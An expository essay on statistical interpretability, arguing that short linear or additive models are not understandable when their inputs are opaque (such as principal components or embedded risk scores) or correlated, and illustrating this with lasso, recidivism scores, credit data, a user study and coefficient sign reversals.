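# Why a sparse model over opaque or correlated features is not interpretable

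## What is a sparse model, and why is it called interpretable?

A sparse model is a statistical formula that predicts an outcome from only a few input variables. Many statisticians and computer scientists call such a model interpretable, meaning that a person can understand how it arrives at a prediction. They contrast it with a black box, a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. The label is disputable because even a short formula can be hard to understand if its inputs are obscure quantities or overlap so heavily that nobody can tell what each one contributes.

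A small example comes from *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020), a comparison of methods for predicting whether someone facing a criminal charge will be charged again within two years. An algorithm built the following score from 1,956 records in Broward County, Florida. A person gets one point for being 31 or younger at the time of the current charge, one point for having at least four earlier misdemeanour charges, and one point for having had any charge in the last three years. A fixed formula, the logistic function, turns the total into a probability:

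probability = 1 / (1 + exp(2 − score))

A score of 0 gives a predicted risk of about 12%, a score of 1 about 27%, a score of 2 exactly 50% and a score of 3 about 73%. A 25-year-old with five earlier misdemeanour charges, the latest two years ago, gets all three points and a predicted risk of 73%. A 40-year-old with the same record gets 2 points and a risk of 50%, and a judge could work out either result from memory.

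Scores of this kind are common. Ustun, Tracà and Rudin (2013) list eight well-known families of medical scores in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification*. One is CHADS₂, which gives one or two points for each of five risk factors to estimate the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat. According to *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016), most scoring systems now used in medicine, criminal justice and credit scoring yield a probability.

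### Coefficients and correlation

Each variable that a model takes in is a feature (or predictor, or input). The number that multiplies it is its coefficient, or weight. Linear regression, the plainest model of this family, predicts with a weighted sum:

ŷ = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ

Here ŷ is the prediction, the x's are the features and the b's are the coefficients. The usual way to find the coefficients is least squares, which picks the values that minimize the sum of squared errors, Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)², over the data.

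A coefficient gives the change in the prediction per unit of its feature with the other features held fixed. Suppose a model predicts house prices from floor area and number of rooms. The coefficient on rooms is then the difference in predicted price between two houses of the same floor area, one of which has its space divided into one more room. It does not measure whether houses with more rooms tend to cost more.

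Coefficients also depend on units, since a price per square metre is a larger number than a price per square foot. To compare them, analysts usually standardise the features first by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that one unit means one standard deviation for every feature. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces linear regression's reputation for being interpretable to this set-up, in which each feature has one coefficient. A large positive coefficient suggests that raising the feature raises the prediction, and a large negative one suggests that raising the feature lowers it.

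Problems arise when features are correlated. Correlation measures how closely two variables follow a straight line together. It runs from −1 to 1, and for standardised variables it is the average of their product. Statisticians speak of collinearity (or multicollinearity) when features correlate so strongly that the others largely predict one of them. They measure it by regressing one feature on all the others and calculating R², the share of its variation that the others account for. The variance inflation factor, 1 / (1 − R²), is the factor by which collinearity multiplies the sampling variance of that feature's coefficient. It equals 1 for a feature unrelated to the others, and by a common rule of thumb, values above 10 indicate severe collinearity. Sharma and colleagues calculated it for a data set of 21,263 superconducting materials, described by 81 features that are mostly summaries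 of atomic properties. The factor was about 10,000 for one feature, a weighted average of atomic radius. That feature had one of the largest coefficients in the fitted model, although the other 80 features account for almost all of its variation.

### How a penalty makes a model sparse

Least squares gives nearly every feature some weight, however useless the feature is. The best-known way to prune the list is the lasso, which Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, introduced as least squares with a ceiling on the sum of the absolute coefficients. An equivalent form puts a price on that sum instead:

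minimise Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |bⱼ|

The analyst chooses λ, and a higher λ leaves fewer features in the model. Some coefficients are exactly zero because the penalty uses their absolute values. Moving a coefficient from 0 to 0.01 adds 0.01λ to the penalty, and the penalty grows at the same rate at every size, so a feature stays out of the model unless giving it a small weight reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty. Ridge regression, an older method, penalises the squares of the coefficients. The same step then adds only 0.0001λ, so almost every feature keeps a little weight.

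Tibshirani uses a two-feature example to show geometrically why the lasso can set coefficients to zero. With one coefficient plotted on each axis, the limit on the sum of their absolute values confines them to a diamond. Its corners lie on the axes, where one coefficient is zero. Points of equal error form ellipses around the least-squares solution, and the lasso solution is where the expanding ellipses first touch the diamond, which is sometimes at a corner. Ridge regression confines the coefficients to a circle, which has no corners, so it rarely sets a coefficient to exactly zero.

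In Tibshirani's example, eight clinical measures predict the level of prostate-specific antigen in men awaiting surgery for prostate cancer. The lasso kept three: the volume of the cancer, the weight of the prostate and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles. Tibshirani writes that the method tends to set some coefficients to exactly zero "and hence gives interpretable models". He infers interpretability from the number of terms, which is persuasive here partly because a urologist already knows what all eight measures are.

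The penalty can also depend directly on the number of terms. Ustun and colleagues fit scoring systems by adding a fixed penalty for each nonzero coefficient and restricting coefficients to a chosen set of values, such as small whole numbers. This is much harder to compute than the lasso, but the penalty is easier to understand. If it is 0.01, a term stays in the model only if it improves accuracy on the training data by at least one percentage point.

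### Curves and neural networks

A straight line is often the wrong shape for a relationship. A generalized additive model, or GAM, replaces each term bⱼxⱼ with a curve:

g(E[y]) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

E[y] is the expected outcome and g is a fixed conversion, such as the one between a probability and a score. Each f takes a single feature, so a reader can plot f and see what that feature adds at every value. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows a GAM for diabetes in which one curve gives the risk at each level of blood glucose two hours into a glucose tolerance test. Linear regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. In the Broward score, every curve is a single step. A GAM is sparse when it has few curves.

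All of these models start from features that somebody defined. Images, sound and text don't come with such features, since a single pixel, for example, means nothing on its own. A neural network computes new features from the raw input in successive layers. These are called learned features because training, rather than a person, determines what they are. In a typical classifier, the last layer is a linear model that takes the final set of learned features as its inputs, and the earlier layers act as a feature extractor. If an engineer makes the last layer sparse, the result is called a sparse head. It has the same form as the Broward score, with a few terms and a weight for each.

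### The case for short formulas

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued forcefully for such models, partly because of human limits. Rudin and colleagues cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can handle about seven things at once, give or take two. They argue that a model within that limit is easier to troubleshoot, to check for typing errors and to question ("what if this input were different?"). Typing errors matter more when a model has many inputs. COMPAS, a proprietary risk tool that American courts use, needs more than 130. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake. If errors are independent, the share is about 73% for forms with 130 entries and 3% for forms with three.

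A person can also correct a short model or add to it. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this, but anyone reading the Broward score can see at once what it leaves out. Whole-number points make it easy to bring in outside information. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* gives the example of subtracting three points for drug treatment to offset four points for past drug arrests. It also describes one kind of GAM as "editable by experts", since a specialist can redraw one curve without changing the others.

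Rudin mainly objects to using a black box for a high-stakes decision and then explaining it with a second, simpler model. If the second model matched the first perfectly, Rudin argues, nobody would need the first; if it doesn't match, it sometimes misrepresents how the first works. A sparse model doesn't need a second model to explain it, because its formula shows the actual calculation. This seems to me the hardest part of the case to answer, though it is a claim about knowing what the model computes. Rudin specifies that "explanation" here refers to how a model works, not how the world works.

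Rudin calls it a myth that simple models predict less well when the data's features are already meaningful, and the recidivism comparison largely supports this view. On two-year predictions in Broward County, the best interpretable models came within 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points of the best black boxes on AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random person who was charged again above a random person who was not. Very short formulas can fall further behind. In Kentucky, with about 250,000 records, a three-term score reached an AUC of about 0.71 for both Black and white defendants, compared with 0.74 and 0.75 for a GAM that used many more features. Rudin and colleagues deny any general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but accept that there is almost always one between accuracy and sparsity.

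Medical statisticians still generally believe that sparse models are interpretable. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) recommends the lasso because a reader can see which variables have nonzero coefficients, but warns that some simple measures of importance are misleading when variables are correlated.

### What the advocates concede

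None of these advocates holds that a short formula is interpretable regardless of what it contains. Rudin writes that interpretability depends on the domain and that sparsity helps in some domains but not others. Rudin and colleagues ask whether anyone would find an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels. They recommend sparsity for tabular data, which they define as data whose features are each meaningful on their own. They add that model builders would not generally equate sparsity with interpretability.

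Ustun and Rudin (2014), in *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification*, observe that correlation between variables gives many linear models coefficients whose signs conflict with what experts believe. They borrow a comparison with the sentence "rhinoceroses can fly", which is easy to understand but which nobody would accept. They propose forcing the signs to agree with prior knowledge, for instance by requiring the rate of fighting in a marriage to count against marital happiness. This makes the formula more acceptable to the expert, but the expert can no longer learn the sign of that coefficient from the data.

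### Two conditions

These concessions show the two conditions that the argument over sparse models depends on. The first is that the reader understands what each input means. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) includes this condition when it names the model it calls interpretable, a sparse linear model "with human-understandable features". Age and earlier charges easily meet the condition, but a learned feature in a neural network doesn't meet it until somebody works out what the feature detects.

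The second condition is that the reader can interpret each coefficient separately. Mucsányi and colleagues allow a coefficient to represent the importance of its feature only if the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale, which is rare in real data. The three-term Kentucky score gives one point for at least two prior arrests, another for at least three and another for at least five. Nobody can earn the third point without the first two, so the points can be added one at a time, with the others held fixed, only in that order. This is simple to fix here because all three terms depend on the number of prior arrests, so a reader can add them up into a single step function.

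A formula can meet either condition and fail the other. A physicist understands both the average atomic mass of a material in the superconductor data and the geometric mean of the same masses. The two features correlate strongly with each other, and both correlate with the critical temperature in the same direction, yet Sharma and colleagues found that least squares gave them coefficients of opposite sign. Conversely, an engineer could train a network whose learned features are uncorrelated, so that each weight in the last layer can be read separately from the others, and still not know what any of the features represent.

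## Can a person work through a formula and still not understand it?

A person can carry out every step of a calculation without knowing what the numbers in it stand for. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) allows for this by dividing model transparency into three properties. Simulatability means that a person can take the model's inputs and weights and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, such as a decision tree branch that covers all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Algorithmic transparency concerns the procedure that fits the model. Mathematicians can prove that least squares arrives at a single best solution, provided that no feature is an exact combination of the others. Lipton notes that nobody could give such a guarantee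 for deep neural networks.

The argument over short formulas is about what someone can learn from an existing formula, so it mostly concerns simulatability and decomposability. Lipton links the common view that lasso models are more interpretable than dense linear ones to simulatability, since fewer terms take less time to work through. Decomposability depends on what the terms contain. It requires, Lipton writes, that "inputs themselves be individually interpretable, disqualifying some models with highly engineered or anonymous features". An engineered feature is a quantity computed from the raw data, such as the logarithm of humidity. An anonymous feature is one whose meaning the data's owner withholds.

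A person can work through a model by hand without understanding its terms, and the reverse is also possible. Anyone can apply a rule that flags a payment whenever x₇ + 2x₁₂ is greater than 3 in seconds, but a reader who doesn't know what x₇ and x₁₂ measure can't tell what kind of payment it flags or whether flagging it is sensible. Rich Caruana and colleagues built a GAM with about 4,000 terms to predict hospital readmission. A doctor could understand the curve for any one named term, but could not add up thousands of them by hand.

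Lipton denies that linear models are interpretable by nature, because they lose simulatability when they have too many features and decomposability when their features are heavily engineered. Linear models often need elaborate hand-built features to predict as well as neural networks, which can start from raw or lightly processed data. In Lipton's example, linear models came close to a neural network on a set of medical records only when they used such features. This is compatible with Rudin's claim about accuracy, which covers only data whose features are already meaningful. When they are not, somebody has to build the features first, and much of what was hard to understand in the model may end up in its inputs.

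### Features as a separate question

*Interpretable machine learning: definitions, methods, and applications* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) lists five ways to make a model interpretable by design: sparsity, simulatability, modularity, feature engineering that draws on expert knowledge, and feature engineering carried out by an algorithm.

In their scheme, a reader can interpret the size and direction of a sparse model's few nonzero parameters, but only after checking that small changes to the data don't change which parameters are nonzero. Simulatability is stricter, since the intended reader must be able to reason through the entire decision process. Their example of a simulatable model is a list of seven if-then statements, fitted to the records of 12,586 patients with an irregular heartbeat, that gives the risk of a stroke within a year. A model is modular if a reader can interpret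 a meaningful part of it independently of the rest. GAMs meet this definition, so the readmission model is still modular despite its 4,000 terms.

Murdoch and colleagues treat feature engineering separately from sparsity, simulatability and modularity, so a model can do well on those three and still have inputs that mean nothing to its audience. They also describe a case where the features were good. To detect clouds over Arctic ice in satellite images, researchers worked with climate scientists to design three features, and a simple classifier using only those three agreed closely with expert labels.

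Murdoch and colleagues are also optimistic about features that an algorithm constructs. They include principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing many variables into a few, among the methods that can often find interpretable dimensions. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) uses the same method as an example of how to get unreadable features, but it makes an exception for components that come with an account of the inputs behind them, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Murdoch and colleagues' own example fits that exception. An algorithm related to principal component analysis broke images of gene activity in fruit-fly embryos into 21 patterns, and biologists could look at each pattern on the embryo and recognise a region that later develops into an organ.

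### A one-term rule on a principal component

A widely used data set on credit-card fraud does not explain what most of its inputs mean. *creditcard* (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, 2015) contains 284,807 transactions that European cardholders made over two days in September 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. Apart from the time and the amount, the inputs are 28 principal components, labelled V1 to V28. The publishers withheld the original variables to protect confidentiality.

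Each principal component is a weighted sum of the original variables. The first component follows the direction in which the data vary most, and each later one follows the direction of greatest remaining variation that is uncorrelated with the components before it. Suppose there are only two original variables, the number of purchases on a card today (n) and the total spent today (s), both standardised and positively correlated. The components are then

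first component = (s + n) / √2

second component = (s − n) / √2

A rule that flags a card when the second component exceeds 2 has one term, but the same rule in the original variables has two: it flags the card when s − n exceeds about 2.8. From this version, a reader can see that the rule picks out cards on which someone spent a lot of money in few purchases. Someone who sees only "second component above 2" can apply the rule just as well without knowing what kind of card it flags.

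The real data set has many more variables. Take a rule that flags a transaction when V14 is below −5, which is a low value, since V14 has a standard deviation of about 1 and ranges from −19 to 11. If z₁ to zₚ are the original variables, measured from their means, the rule becomes

a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + aₚzₚ < −5

Written in the original variables, a component must have at least 28 terms, because principal component analysis never produces more components than there were variables. Nearly all of the weights will normally differ from zero, since the method, unlike the lasso, has no penalty that would remove the small ones. Adding a second component doesn't make the sum longer, but it combines the two sets of weights. If a model multiplies V14 by 2 and V17 by 3, each original variable gets twice its weight in V14 plus three times its weight in V17. The short formula is therefore equivalent to a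 dense formula in the original variables, which outsiders can't write out because they don't have the component weights.

Very short rules work on these data. OpenML, the public repository that hosts the data, reports an AUC of 0.84 for a decision stump, a rule with one threshold on one feature. All but two of the available features are components. The components, V1 to V28, are uncorrelated by construction, so collinearity isn't the problem either.

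The publishers had a good reason to withhold the original variables. Zytek and colleagues found two papers that concluded uninterpretable features may be preferable where privacy matters. The bank or processor that holds the original variables could in principle expand every component, so whether the V14 rule is decomposable depends partly on who is reading it.

### A score inside a score

The second example has named inputs and comes from a 2018 challenge in which FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, asked researchers to build an explainable model of home-loan risk. According to *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020), the data cover 10,459 customers who requested credit lines of $5,000 to $150,000, with 23 features for each. The task was to predict whether a customer would become more than 90 days overdue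 within 24 months.

Most of the features are facts about a credit history, such as the number of recent credit inquiries, but one, ExternalRiskEstimate, is a summary risk score. A lender could write a rule that approves everyone with an ExternalRiskEstimate of at least 72, and a loan officer could apply it at a glance. The rule would leave the assessment of each applicant to whatever calculation produced the score.

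Researchers who worked with the data disagree about how much this matters. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), an entry in the challenge, describes each of the 23 features as interpretable. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) describes an attempt to imitate the explanations a loan officer might give. The researchers first deleted ExternalRiskEstimate because it made explanations more opaque. One of the resulting rules approves applicants with low debt and no credit inquiries in the last two years, conditions that an applicant can check and, with time, meet.

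Both views are defensible, because they suit different readers. Lenders use credit scores every day and know what a high one implies about a borrower. Applicants want to know what counted against them, which they can't learn from the name of a score. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (2019) classes ExternalRiskEstimate, along with the age of the oldest account, as a feature that the applicant is not free to change. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) gives an automatically generated explanation on these data: the applicant could have received a good rating if ExternalRiskEstimate had been 72 rather than −9. OpenML notes that −9 is a special code in this data set, not a real score, so the applicant learns only that a good credit score would have helped.

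FICO's own evaluation tested simulatability rather than this kind of understanding. The entry that came first, described in *AI Explainability 360* (2021), had two rules of three conditions each and was 72% accurate, against about 74% for the best model of any kind. FICO showed explanations, without the predictions, to data scientists who knew the field, and asked them to predict the model's output. A judge can compare a number with a threshold without knowing where the number came from, so an entry could do well whether or not anyone understood its inputs. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* points out that even an uninterpretable algorithm might pass such a test simply by predicting accurately.

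### What a feature needs

Features with readable names can also confuse people. Zytek and colleagues worked with social workers who screen reports of possible child abuse and decide which to investigate. The screeners had a risk score from 1 to 20, which came from a lasso model that took in more than 400 features. People had chosen every feature by hand and described it in ordinary language, but most of the screeners' confusion and distrust still came from the features, and little from the model or the type of explanation. Some wordings were awkward, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Other features were clear but seemed unrelated to risk. One expert saw that two parents with missing dates of birth significantly lowered the score, and could not imagine why that would protect a child.

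From this and four other projects, in education, computer security, heart surgery and satellite monitoring, they drew up a list of properties that a feature may have or lack. They also reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features and found that only 30 gave even a brief definition, which usually amounted to saying that humans had made the feature or could tell what it refers to. Their own list separates several things that the word "interpretable" runs together:

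- A readable feature uses words or codes that its audience knows. "Age" is readable and "x12" is not.
- A human-worded feature also uses the most natural phrasing, such as "the child has no siblings" instead of "the child has siblings: FALSE".
- An understandable feature refers to something in the world that users can reason about. Age usually qualifies, and the logarithm of humidity may not.
- A meaningful feature is one that users have reason to believe is related to the outcome. The missing dates of birth failed here.
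- A trackable feature can be followed back to the raw data behind it.
- A simulatable feature is one whose value the user could recompute from the raw data.

Other entries describe what the model needs, above all that a feature be predictive and in the right format. These requirements can conflict with what a reader needs. For example, standardising a feature often helps the model, but Zytek and colleagues find that it almost never leaves the feature interpretable.

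The list helps identify the problem in each of the two credit examples. V14 is useful to a model, but it is neither readable nor trackable for anyone outside the project. ExternalRiskEstimate is readable, and any lender would expect it to be related to repayment, but an applicant can't recompute it. For Lipton, "simulatable" means that a person can get from the inputs to the prediction, while for Zytek and colleagues it means that a person can get from the raw data to the inputs. A rule with one threshold on ExternalRiskEstimate is easily simulatable in Lipton's sense but not in theirs.

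### What people do with a visible formula

These distinctions leave open whether a formula that passes every test helps the people who use it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments on this with 3,800 participants, having registered their hypotheses in advance. The participants, whom they recruited online, estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model. Some had a model with two features and others one with eight, and within each group some could see the weights and others could not. The two-feature model was

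price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The researchers fitted the eight-feature model and chose the apartments so that both models gave the same rounded prediction for every ordinary apartment. All participants also saw the same eight facts about each apartment, so only the presentation of the model differed. For each one they first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. A further group had no model. The first experiment had 1,250 participants, and the version of the study published in 2021 gives these average results for ten ordinary apartments:

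| What participants saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the model's | Error in estimating the actual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible weights | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, visible weights | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, hidden weights | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, hidden weights | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
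| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

The short visible formula made the model easier to simulate, but participants who saw eight weights were the worst of all at guessing what the model would predict. Having a model clearly improved people's price estimates, but the size of the improvement did not differ significantly among the four presentations. People did not follow the short visible model more closely than the long hidden one, although they would have done better by adopting the model's predictions.

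The last two apartments tested whether participants would notice a model's mistake. One, a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had sold for about $649,000. The two-feature model predicted $1.19 million because it gives so much weight to bathrooms. Participants with a model estimated this apartment's price less accurately than those without one, and those who could see the weights did worse than those who could not. The researchers invented the other apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both models predicted a price of about $1.5 million, and participants who could see the weights stayed closer to that inflated figure than those who could not.

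A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results. In a third, participants made their own estimates before they saw any model, and the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared. This led Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues to suspect that seeing the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, they warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again corrected the model less when they weren't warned, but there was no significant difference among those who were.

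These participants understood every input, such as the number of bathrooms. The two-feature formula was also simulatable, yet people who could see it were worse at catching its largest errors than people who could not. This weakens the argument that short models are easier to troubleshoot, at least for lay users working through one case after another. It is weaker evidence about specialists or other kinds of decisions, and the researchers caution that details of their two models may have mattered. For example, the eight-feature model had a negative weight on the total number of rooms, because that number correlates with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, and participants may have taken the minus sign for a mistake.

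The visible weights were very useful to the researchers themselves. They could see that the model added $350,000 to its predicted price for an extra bathroom with everything else held fixed, and they used this to design apartments that it would overprice. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. A short formula seems more useful to someone looking for its faults than to someone using it to complete a task.

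### Is handing over the formula an explanation?

A practical version of this question has come up in European law. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weighting. It had also given her a score that indicated very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

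An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the company should disclose the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value it assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to release a list of other scores from the same period so that the customer could check the accuracy of the information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law requires.

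In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice held that the customer has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. A company can't meet this duty by the "mere communication of a complex mathematical formula", or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used and how. One suitable way to explain this is to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

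The judgment refers to complex formulas, so it doesn't rule out using a short score on familiar inputs, such as the Broward County recidivism score, as most of an explanation. A short formula on opaque inputs would be harder to defend, because a reason like "We refused you because V14 was below −5" doesn't tell people which of their data counted.

Defenders of simple models can reply that people often need only to check a calculation, and simulatability is enough for that. Someone who has the formula, the input values and the threshold can redo the sum. If the result differs from the official one, the decision is wrong, whatever the inputs mean. The Vienna expert wanted the formula for much this reason. In a case where the reported score contradicted the actual decision, a recalculation could have shown which was wrong. A formula can also reveal faults in the rule itself. FICO required the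 predicted risk to move in only one direction as certain inputs increase, and *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* observes that an applicant has grounds to contest a decision if they can show that the model breaks a sensible constraint of this kind.

The reply is right about arithmetic, and being able to check it is an advantage over a secret model. But many challenges concern the facts that go into the sum, or whether those facts should count. Lipton argues that an explanation helps people contest a decision only if it makes claims they could show to be false and gives them a way to change the decision when they do. A defendant in Broward County can dispute the claim that they had four earlier misdemeanour charges. A cardholder whose bank blocks a payment because V14 was −6 can confirm that −6 is less than −5, but to object that the bank had recorded the wrong country for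 the purchase, they would have to know whether the country enters into V14 and with what weight.

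## Why can a coefficient have the opposite sign to the variable's own correlation?

In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Lipton uses this example to warn that a linear model's weights can seem intuitive but still be fragile.

Suppose a town has 1,000 frail residents and 1,000 healthy ones, and a flu vaccine halves everyone's risk. Without the vaccine, 20% of frail residents and 4% of healthy ones catch flu. If 80% of the frail residents are vaccinated but only 20% of the healthy ones are, then 84 of the 1,000 vaccinated residents catch flu, compared with 72 of the 1,000 unvaccinated ones. A linear model with vaccination as its only feature gives it a weight of +1.2 percentage points, as if the vaccine caused flu. Adding a feature for frailty changes the weight on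 vaccination to −6 points. Both weights describe the town's records correctly, because vaccinated residents catch flu more often overall, since most of them are frail, but less often than unvaccinated residents who are equally frail.

### A formula for two features

With two features, three correlations determine both coefficients. Standardise the outcome y and the features x₁ and x₂. Let r₁ and r₂ be the correlations of the features with the outcome, and r₁₂ their correlation with each other. Least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with each feature, since otherwise a small change in that feature's weight would reduce them. This condition gives two equations:

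r₁ = b₁ + r₁₂b₂

r₂ = b₂ + r₁₂b₁

So a feature's correlation with the outcome is its own coefficient plus a share of the other feature's coefficient, and the share is larger when the two features are more alike. Substituting b₁ = r₁ − r₁₂b₂ into the second equation gives

b₂ = (r₂ − r₁₂r₁) / (1 − r₁₂²)

and swapping the subscripts gives b₁. The denominator is positive, so the sign of b₂ depends on the numerator. If r₂ is positive, b₂ is negative whenever r₁₂r₁ is greater than r₂.

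In the house price example, let x₁ be floor area and x₂ be number of rooms. If floor area correlates with price at 0.6, rooms correlate with price at 0.4, and the two features correlate with each other at 0.8, the formula gives b₁ = 0.78 and b₂ = −0.22. A house whose number of rooms is one standard deviation above average tends to have a floor area 0.8 standard deviations above average. From the extra area alone, we would predict a price 0.48 standard deviations above average (0.8 × 0.6), but the average price of such houses is only 0.4 above. They are cheap for their size, so the weight on rooms is negative. Adding rooms to a model that already has floor area raises R² only from 0.36 to 0.38.

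A feature can also get a large weight when it is uncorrelated with the outcome. If r₁ = 0.6, r₂ = 0 and r₁₂ = 0.6, then b₁ = 0.94 and b₂ = −0.56, and R² rises from 0.36 to 0.56. This happens because x₂ predicts a part of x₁ that is unrelated to y, and the negative weight subtracts that part. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable.

The same calculation works for any number of features, and Chatterjee, Hastie and Tibshirani (2025) prove the exact condition for a sign reversal in *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression*. A feature's slope on its own equals its coefficient plus a contribution from every other feature in the model. Each contribution is the other feature's coefficient times the slope from regressing the other feature on this one. The sign reverses when the contributions with the opposite sign to the coefficient outweigh the coefficient and the contributions with the same sign.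 The model's formula includes none of these slopes, so someone who has only the formula can't tell which of its signs are reversed.

### Real reversals and accidental ones

The negative weight on rooms follows from the three correlations. If those correlations hold in the whole population, collecting more data only makes the minus sign more certain. Other reversals are accidents of the sample. With two standardised features and n cases, the standard error of b₂ is roughly the square root of

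(1 − R²) / n × 1 / (1 − r₁₂²)

The last factor is the variance inflation factor. At r₁₂ = 0.8 it is 2.8, and at r₁₂ = 0.98 it is about 25.

Suppose two features correlate at 0.98 and each has a true coefficient of +0.3. In a sample of 50, the standard error of each estimated coefficient is about 0.57, so each estimate is negative in roughly 30% of samples. Such a sample is enough to estimate the sum of the two coefficients well, but not how that sum divides between them. In a sample of 5,000, the standard error falls to about 0.06 and wrong signs almost never occur.

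The genuine reversal on rooms is also uncertain in a small sample. With 50 houses its standard error is 0.19, so a weight of −0.22 could easily have come out positive. The suppressor's sign is much more certain, with a weight of −0.56 and a standard error of 0.12. A confidence interval helps readers judge whether a surprising sign is due to chance, but even when it excludes zero, they still have to work out what the sign means.

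Reversals are common in published models. Chatterjee and colleagues fitted a lasso to about 70% of a data set with 559 protein markers from 81 people, most of whom had cancer. It kept 12 markers, two of which changed sign. One had a slope of −0.34 on its own and +6.25 in the model, and the other went from +1.81 to −6.27. Both slopes were very weak on their own compared with the strongest marker's −49. This would fit either a suppressor or noise, and it is hard to tell which with so few people. In their data on 205 cars, the lasso reversed seven signs. For example, cars with wider engine cylinders cost more, but the weight on cylinder width was negative in a model that also contained engine size and horsepower.

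Sign reversals also occur in much larger samples. In *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression for Biobank-Scale High-Dimensional Omics Data*, Richland, Kiiskinen and colleagues (2025) used the lasso to predict traits from about a million genetic variants in 336,442 British people. Nearby variants on a chromosome are often strongly correlated.

| Trait | Variants with nonzero weight | Variants whose sign flipped |
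|---|---|---|
| Height | 55,038 | 6,698 |
| Body mass index | 33,076 | 103 |
| Coronary heart disease | 2,615 | 2 |
| Asthma | 5,556 | 2 |

Richland and colleagues expected few reversals for the two diseases because those models have fewer terms. The number of terms can't be the whole reason, since the model for body mass index has 60% as many terms as the one for height but only one sixty-fifth as many reversals. The model for height also predicts far better, so perhaps the signal was strong enough for the lasso to fit small differences between neighbouring variants.

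### From pilot tests to paradoxes

The psychologist Paul Horst described suppressor variables in 1941. The usual example is pilot selection, where written tests of mechanical and spatial ability predicted success in training but also depended on how well a candidate could read. Verbal ability was almost unrelated to flying, so giving it a negative weight corrected the other scores for reading skill.

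In 1974 Anthony Conger widened the definition of a suppressor to any variable that increases another variable's predictive weight when it is included. Under this definition, the number of rooms is also a suppressor, even though it correlates with price, because including it raises the weight on floor area from 0.60 to 0.78. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, note that the definitions in this literature partly contradict one another, and that some make sense only for linear models.

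Lynn Friedman and Melanie Wall used graphs in 2005 to show how the coefficients change as the correlation between two features grows. The formula above gives the same picture for the house prices, with the correlations with price fixed at 0.6 and 0.4:

| Correlation between area and rooms | Weight on area | Weight on rooms | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
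| 0.67 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | −0.22 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 1.26 | −0.74 | 0.46 |

The weight on rooms moves smoothly from positive to negative, while the correlation between rooms and price stays the same. R² falls at first as the two features become redundant, then rises as the difference between them becomes informative.

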